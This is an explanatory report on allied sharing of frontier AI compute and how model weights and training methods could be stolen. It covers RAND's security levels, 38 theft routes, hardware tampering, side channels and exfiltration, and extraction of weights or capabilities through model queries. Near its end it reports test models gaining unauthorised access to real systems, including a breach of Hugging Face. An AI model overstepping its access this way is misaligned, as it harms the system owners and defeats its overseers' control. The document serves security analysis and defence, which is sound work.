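# Sharing frontier AI infrastructure among allied states: espionage, model theft and the limits of joint projects

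## What allies would share and what a spy would want

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a handful of organisations can build one, because the work takes enormous computing power, most of which is in the United States. Allied countries can use an American model, offer land and electricity for American data centres, or pool their money and computers to train a model together. Each arrangement gives more people, in more buildings and under more governments, some contact with the model and the methods used to build it. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want both.

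### Training, inference and weights

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a piece of computer code, into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which does not change the weights. Training and inference both need computing power, or "compute", which in practice means thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. Analysts often count these chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

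*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not. A country of six million people that wants its own frontier model therefore faces the same training cost as a country of three hundred million, which is fifty times as much per person. The core of the economic case for pooling is that ten countries splitting the training cost evenly would each pay a tenth of it, though each would still pay to serve its own users.

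Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a thief might want the results of this other work as well as the finished models.

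### Three forms of sharing

In the lightest arrangement, a state uses an ally's model through an interface. Its staff send requests over a network and get answers back, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. This costs almost nothing up front, but the supplier or the supplier's government can restrict the service, degrade it or switch it off. Abecassis and colleagues also worry that a state whose companies run the model could copy the sensitive data that foreign users send to it. They add that a private firm can change suppliers if it grows uneasy, whereas citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model.

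A frontier AI data centre built on an ally's soil puts valuable assets in that country. Chips that run a model must hold its weights in memory, so a site that serves a frontier model has a working copy of it, and a site that trains one also has the training code and data. The host state controls the police, the power grid and the permits, while the owner, often an American company, controls the machines. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a survey of 47 countries and territories, distinguishes activities that belong to firms headquartered in a country from foreign-owned activities on its territory, and says that neither alone gives the government control. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that adversaries who want to harm a rival will increasingly focus on data centres.

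In a joint project, several states pay for one training effort on pooled compute and all have a claim on the result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a project led by the United States, with its allies and private companies as partners. Abecassis and colleagues want one without the United States, made up of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have real AI talent and resources but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. Members would bring researchers and data as well as chips. According to the Abecassis memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people born in a third country who settled in California long ago. Abecassis and colleagues hope some of them would go home.

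### Who has the compute, and what the frontier costs

Most writers quote national shares of AI computing capacity from Epoch AI's count of large AI clusters. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity and China 15 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union's share at 5 per cent, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts it at less than 5. The bridge-power memo's figures for October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

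These numbers rest on a partial sample, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Chinese operators disclose little, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second measurement, based on customs records, in *Geopolitics of AI*. By this measure, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) reported from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the same report, the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was 78 per cent. China's share was 18 per cent by number of chips but about 10 per cent by performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.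 The two methods agree on the American share to within a few points, but the Chinese share is less certain.

By Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines stood. Google alone holds about a quarter. The allies start from very little. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European capacity will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, if companies and governments build most of what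 they have announced. Even then, it puts Europe's share of the world total below the roughly 11 per cent it projects for all countries outside the United States, China and Europe.

Abecassis and colleagues project the price of the leading training run and the leading cluster as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
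| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Both rows are simple extrapolations. The first starts from an estimated $480 million for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. The second starts from the hardware behind Grok-3 and grows by a factor of 1.9. The run figures include hardware and electricity but not salaries, and in an earlier study of frontier models Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost. According to the memo's notes, the projections should be treated with caution. The notes also list others that are far higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had anticipated runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2026.

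So far, no single run has cost that much. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Total spending is much higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities behind it between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't measure F alone. But it suggests that the cost of one run, or even of one cluster, is far below the cost of staying at the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites the company's prospectus as showing that it has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure.

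The EU's commitment of about €20 billion to AI computing sites is modest by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership need not match American spending, citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier on smaller budgets through better design. But they concede that keeping up as the frontier moves would probably take significantly more investment than the partnership's members now plan. If they are right, a joint project among the bridge powers needs either many members or one very rich member.

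According to the memo, a state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent and exposes itself to cut-offs, data theft and poor terms of trade, but a state that holds back may fall behind in productivity, science and military power. The United States, as the leading state, also has reasons to share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed of construction matters more than electricity prices, taxes and tariffs. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Getting from project approval to running chips takes around 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. An extra year would drop the United States from second to fifth in the ranking, and grid limits, permitting rules and local opposition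 are tightening there, so American companies are looking abroad for sites.

### What a thief could take

A spy would want the weights most, since anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the files in the range of terabytes and calls copying them trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The files sit in the storage of the training cluster and in every data centre that serves the model. A thief who gets them avoids the cost of developing the model and can run it for his own purposes, train it further on his own data, and remove whatever restrictions the developer put on it. He still has to pay for inference, so a state that is short of chips could use a stolen model for its most valuable work but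 could not offer it to its whole economy. Protection of the weights varies, and RAND, an American research institute, grades it on a five-step scale from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the strongest states.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time, if ever. The copy runs offline on any sufficient set of chips, and further copies cost almost nothing. A developer can close the account of a customer who abuses an interface, but has no similar way to disable stolen weights. Even if the developer trains a better model, the stolen one still works as well as before. Courts might punish a company that openly sold access to a stolen model, but they have no such hold over an intelligence service that uses one in secret. However, a thief who takes an encrypted file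 without its key cannot run the model.

A stolen model loses value as open models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models generally trail the best closed models by more than six months, but note that some trail by only about three months on certain capabilities. By these estimates, a stolen model keeps its holder ahead of the open ones for some months. That lead could matter a great deal in a cyber campaign, for example, but may be too short to change an economy.

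Algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train and run models well, stay useful for longer than weights. They include which designs work, which data mixtures help and which promising ideas turned out to be dead ends. They take up hardly any space, and a useful one may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Some are written down in code and internal documents, while others are only in researchers' heads. If nine-tenths of development compute goes on work other than the final training runs, as in OpenAI's 2024 spending, and much of that work is finding out which methods succeed, then Epoch AI observes that a competitor who learns the answers can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the competitor still needs the compute to train a model, but can apply the same insights to the next model too. Leading laboratories keep this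 knowledge as trade secrets because a patent would publish it, but secrecy offers little protection once a rival has learned it.

Training data is probably the bulkiest of the digital assets, and most of it is hardly worth stealing because it is already on the public internet. The expensive part is the data that experts have labelled, corrected or written for training, which companies produce privately and keep to themselves. A thief could use it to improve their own model. A joint project would add a new kind of target, because Abecassis and colleagues want members to pool national and industrial data sets that no company now has in one place. A foreign intelligence service could want this data for what it reveals about the member states, even if it had no use for it in training.

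Chips are the only asset on the list that a thief has to move physically. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts them at tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand above supply, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. The usual crime is diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country passes them on. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000, which would be about a third of all China's compute. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. A thief who also has stolen model weights can use smuggled chips to run a frontier model.

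Every customer of a model receives some of its outputs, which are the answers it gives. One answer is worth little, but several million well-chosen ones can be used to train another model to imitate the first, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used it on one of OpenAI's models to build R1. Distillation produces an imitation rather than a copy, but researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model's weights by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to secure weights, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that no reliable defence against such extraction was known. Limiting a partner to using the model through an interface therefore keeps the weights file away from it but does not eliminate the risk.

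### The cost of letting partners in

If ten states shared the cluster projected for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion instead of $20.6 billion. In return, each would want its own engineers on the project, a say over where the machines are located, and some assurance that it could keep using the model after a quarrel or a change of government elsewhere. The firmest assurance is a copy of the weights on its own soil. A spy needs much the same things that make the project worth joining. Giving partners access only through an interface would be an easier solution, but it would bring back the dependency they wanted to escape.

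The most useful contributions don't always come from the partners a security officer would choose. The United Arab Emirates builds fastest and ranks first in the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but they recommend a coalition of democracies, and the Emirates is not a democracy. Malaysia is another awkward case. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with some $3 billion of smuggled chips. This evidence shows that goods can pass through a friendly country to the state that the controls are meant to exclude. It doesn't show that the Malaysian government was involved or that model weights would leak the same way.

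The bridge powers have the same suspicion of the United States. Abecassis and colleagues advise a partnership to use as little foreign-owned compute as it can, because whoever runs the machines might read the data and algorithms on them, tamper with the model or cut off access. American companies face this problem with one another. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and competitors. It warns shareholders in its prospectus that these suppliers may learn how its business runs and how much compute it needs.

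## How model weights can be stolen from a data centre

However allies share a frontier model, its weights are stored in at least one data centre, and usually in several. The most detailed public account of how someone could steal them is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from the same report. The report describes conditions in mid-2024, when AI models could do little hacking by themselves and some of the defences it recommends were not ready for use, so it can't show how well any company protects its models today.

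### The routes to the weights

RAND's researchers listed 38 routes for stealing model weights and sorted them into nine categories. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes successfully, usually against targets other than AI models.

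| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses flaws in software, from ones with a published fix to ones that nobody else has found |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks staff into giving up a login, finds or guesses passwords, or turns a small foothold into wider permissions |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Attacks the login or encryption system itself, for example through a deliberate backdoor |
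| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less secure copy of the file or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, taps lines or reads signals that equipment leaks |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters a site or plants a device, at the extreme by armed break-in or military takeover |
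| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's equipment, code or access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants staff, or puts pressure on the organisation |

A strong defence in one category does little for the others. A company can encrypt its main store of weights flawlessly and still have a spare copy stolen from a less secure machine.

RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. Each score represents the chance that one operation could use the route to get closer to the weights. If a route works one time in ten, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states, leaked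 signals and attackers with large stocks of unknown software flaws. RAND's scores are therefore least certain for the threats that matter most to a project between governments.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND classifies individual operations rather than the countries that run them. An intelligence service may run more than a hundred standard operations a year and give its best people and tools to only a handful. A company that could stop a standard operation might still fail to stop a priority one. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), to which security staff from several AI companies contributed, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

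Each security level matches one class of attacker and includes everything that the levels below it require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, minimal permissions, regular software updates, a cloud provider's ordinary data centre security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption whenever they move, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
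| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated weight storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

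Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a machine is processing it.

RAND assigned most defences to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who can use the route the defence blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are feasible only for the two classes of state attacker. A company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to block those eight and may never have thought about them.

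RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that any company trying for it would need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top class of attacker. If the latter are right, SL5 would make a theft slower and more expensive but would not prevent it.

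Not every project needs SL5, the highest security level. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, told AI Frontiers that it makes sense for a model that a highly capable rival with its own AI programme would make a top priority for theft. He also said that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups. A joint project between allied governments would probably be such a priority, because it would be built for strategic purposes.

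RAND assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that has to act in secret. It warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders.

### Training, storage and inference

During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in pieces and exchange data constantly. The training program also saves a full copy to storage at intervals, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. Engineers and automated tools need broad permissions on the cluster to keep training running. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts gains the same permissions, and if these include the right to decrypt the weights, encryption won't prevent the theft.

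The first break-in may happen far from the data centre. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords. It began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

A training cluster runs a lot of software that the AI company didn't write, and any of it may contain flaws. The most valuable to an attacker are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. In nine years, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects capable attackers to hold several at any time. A zero-day is expensive to find but cheap to reuse, although each use risks revealing it. The cost of breaking into a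 system from scratch is therefore a misleading measure of its safety, because a state has already paid most of that cost for other operations.

After training, the weights go into storage, where they are easiest to protect because nothing needs to run there. But there are many copies to protect, because adapting the model, studying its internal workings and testing it are all easier with the weights close at hand. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that some companies still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected them to retreat to data centres. Some of RAND's experts said that the weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, but others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

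Inference exposes the weights most widely. On ordinary hardware, the weights must be unencrypted while the model runs, and the machines must accept requests from outside. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company offered its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A weakness at any site that serves a model could therefore put its weights at risk, whoever operates the site. In 2024, RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

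RAND treats a model that another organisation runs on its own premises as a separate type of environment. A partner state that insisted on a copy of the weights would have a similar arrangement. The developer would then depend on the partner's guards, administrators and software updates as well as its own.

Stolen weights can also be more useful than the service customers pay for. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's generally available model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as its invitation-only model Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, but these are separate from the weights, so a thief who stole the weights from a site serving Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

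### Tampered hardware and leaked signals

An attacker can also compromise a data centre before anyone switches it on. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, describes how someone could alter chips, cables, cooling or power equipment on the way to the site to create a hidden way in. The altered part need not look suspicious. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

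Many data centre parts come from China, the country that builders fear most. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, pointed out that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical components. Some of these had waiting lists of several years, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A builder in a hurry can't easily turn down the only supplier. The problem is also hard to fix afterwards. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could bring them up to the necessary standard.

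A chip's power draw and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the calculation it is performing. By measuring them closely enough, an attacker may be able to work out a secret that the chip is using without tampering with the equipment. This is called a side-channel attack. It usually targets an encryption key because keys are so small. A common type is 32 bytes long, while a two-terabyte weights file is about sixty billion times as large. A side channel is therefore more likely to help a thief decrypt a weights file obtained in some other way than to extract the file itself.

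IAPS thinks that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, but outside researchers can't easily check because manufacturers keep their designs secret. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about how feasible the method is. The danger is plausible, but nobody outside a few companies and intelligence services seems to know how large it is.

The chips have a related weakness. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate the data in their memory, but rely on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to do it. Chip makers also do not design against physical attacks. This may be tolerable for a company that controls its building, but it is a more serious gap when someone else owns the building.

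### Getting the file out

A thief who reaches the weights still has to move terabytes of data without being stopped. A two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to transfer over a fast link of ten gigabits per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second, long enough that someone may notice. IAPS considers weights unusually defensible because a thief has to transfer them as data and cannot memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

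The most obvious route for stealing weights is the main network, which carries the model's training data and its answers to users. Operators watch this network most closely. Most data centres also have a management network, which technicians use to restart, update and repair machines, even ones whose normal software has crashed. It gives deep access to the equipment, and responsibility for securing it may be divided among the chip maker, the server maker and the data centre operator. IAPS regards weaknesses caused by gaps between companies' responsibilities as among the most urgent to fix. Weights could also leave through a covert channel, which hides data inside something that looks harmless, such as ordinary traffic. Covert channels tend to be slow, so the large size of the weights protects them better against this kind of theft than against theft over a fast network.

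RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. Some saw this as an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously obstruct normal work. Anthropic uses such limits and says in its February report that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't say that they make one impossible.

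A top state operation would try several of these approaches at once. AI Frontiers describes one in which hackers attack the network, recruiters look for willing employees, a logistics team tampers with hardware the data centre has ordered, and specialists measure the building's emissions, with a physical break-in as the last resort. The operation could succeed even if most of these attempts failed.

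### Where the laboratories stand

RAND did not grade any company by name in 2024. The closest assessment from about that time is a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, in which a former member of Anthropic's security team judged that the industry was not yet as secure as it needed to be. The talk does not establish that every company fell short of SL3, although later estimates make that likely.

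The Gladstone report of April 2025 went further, concluding that neither the data centres nor the laboratories were secure enough to keep a state from stealing weights. The year-long research included interviews with officials, data centre operators and former laboratory staff, and an inspection of one site with former special forces specialists in cyber-espionage. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would allow such a theft, one of which had gone unaddressed for months after being reported on the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. This is better evidence than a general impression, but most of it is second-hand, and the version that TIME saw left out the details of the attacks. A visit to one data centre also can't support a claim about all of them, even if the claim is right.

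A month later, Thiergart, who leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, gave her own estimate that most frontier laboratories had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much lower. She noted that nobody states such things publicly.

The companies have since become a little more forthcoming. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post written when such statements were new, reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2. xAI said its security was sufficient against a motivated non-state thief, which the blogger found very implausible. OpenAI did not specify a class of attacker, and the blogger guessed that its security was slightly above SL2.

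In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considers its stronger models well protected against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Defending against states and such insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The protection Anthropic describes resembles RAND's SL3 but covers only part of it, because SL3 also includes defence against insiders.

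Other 2026 assessments reach similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3 and cites a recent series of reported lapses at Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments. According to the report, a coordinated effort could bring some improvements quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

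The figures from Thiergart and the bloggers are informed opinions, and the companies' statements are self-assessments. None of these judgements is based on a published test in which outsiders tried to steal a frontier model's weights.

Anthropic's admission probably deserves more trust than the claims of strong security, since a company has little reason to understate its security. The estimates rise from roughly SL2 to roughly SL3 between 2025 and 2026, and all of them imply that a determined enough state could steal the weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. Its task force wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

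### What AI hacking changes

RAND's attacker classes reflect how many skilled people, how much money and how much time an operation has. With AI models that can hack, what an attacker can do depends less on those resources.

The best public measurement of AI cyber capabilities concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 per cent interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model is ahead of the trend, but by an uncertain amount.

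The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked software tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

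AI models that are better at writing exploits matter most for flaws that are already public. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the weakness was, and every machine without the update remains vulnerable. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take skill or a ready-made tool. Epoch AI expects that if models that can do this became widely available, defenders would have to install fixes much faster. A laboratory that shares a cluster with several partners would have to get all of them to do so.

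Stealing weights also takes many steps in the right order. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

AI models have also breached systems outside simulations. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed that same month, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report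 September 2026* (2026) concludes from criminal cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. That is the company's interpretation of cases it detected itself, and none of them involved its strongest models.

RAND's levels depend on the attacker, so a laboratory's level can drop even if its defences stay the same. Defences that stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang once it has a strong AI model. AI helps attackers most with software flaws and stolen logins, and much less with planting an employee, altering a shipment of servers or getting past a guard. States keep a large advantage in those last three tasks. Defenders can also use the models to find and fix their own flaws first, but an attacker needs only one flaw left unfixed on any system.

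### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. RAND cites two models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, whose weights leaked permanently while the models were near the frontier, though it treats one case as arguable and attributes neither to a state.

None of the known break-ins at AI companies is confirmed to have taken model weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked, but apparently no training data or algorithms. TIME reports that Gladstone heard of an attack on an American company's AI data centre in which thieves took intellectual property, but it doesn't identify the company or say whether the property included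 weights.

In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that China-based companies were using distillation to extract the abilities of American frontier models, as reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). This is weak evidence that stolen weights are not in wide use in China, because a company that had them would have less need to imitate the model through its answers. We can infer little from it about whether an intelligence service might hold stolen weights without sharing them.

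The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring either. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Most AI companies also have no duty to report a breach. OpenAI didn't report its 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the hacker acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

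## Losses through people, research methods and model outputs

A laboratory could stop every attack on its weights file and still lose much of the file's value, because a rival can hire the people who trained the model, or buy an account and train its own model on the original's answers.

### Methods that fit in a conversation

RAND followed its study of model weights with one on algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train and run models well. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts. Like the earlier study, it lists routes of attack and sets out five levels of protection. To show the value of such knowledge, it cites a finding that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years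 out of date needs eight times as much compute for the same result. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to a country with good engineers and too few chips, which is roughly China's position.

One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, although it would not have gained a new model to run. A thief who couldn't use such an idea could still sell it to someone with the necessary chips, data and engineers.

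RAND's rule of keeping weights only on servers cannot protect research methods, because the people who use a method have to know it. A training recipe may exist in several forms, including code and what developers remember, so guarding the code does not stop a developer from disclosing the recipe. Copies also build up in chat logs, slides, draft papers and abandoned experiments. Anyone who obtains the weights can also learn some of the methods used to produce them.

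Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could leak an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

Of the 44 routes of attack in the study, 38 come from the earlier study on weights. The six new ones are elicitation (drawing information out of someone through apparently innocent conversation), former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and doctored training data that later causes a model to leak secrets. AI researchers make good targets for elicitation because they are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Former employees may not realise that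 what they remember is secret either. The experts consistently gave spying through people the highest priority, and they thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee.

A hidden camera can record a diagram on a whiteboard, though it is nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, that vibrated as someone talked in the room.

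AI tools create new ways for information to leak. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal restricted code to an employee who isn't authorized to see it. Companies are also writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) warned that this turns experience into files that a thief can copy. In the past, a thief who stole the design of a complicated machine still lacked the engineers' experience of keeping it running.

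### What protecting methods would take

RAND's levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes the measures needed to protect weights at the same level and adds others.

| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders on key devices | Minimal |
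| ISL2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it, encrypted devices and channels, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists, labels on sensitive documents, no personal devices, systems that catch outgoing files, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, two people present for the most sensitive access, rooms shielded against sound and radio, strict travel rules, a duty to report relationships | Changes how the organisation works |
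| ISL5 | Isolated sites, government-style clearances, nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of not telling people what they don't need to know. By ISL4, computer systems enforce it, and a planted employee should be able to reach only one area of research. This harms research because good ideas often come from combining several areas.

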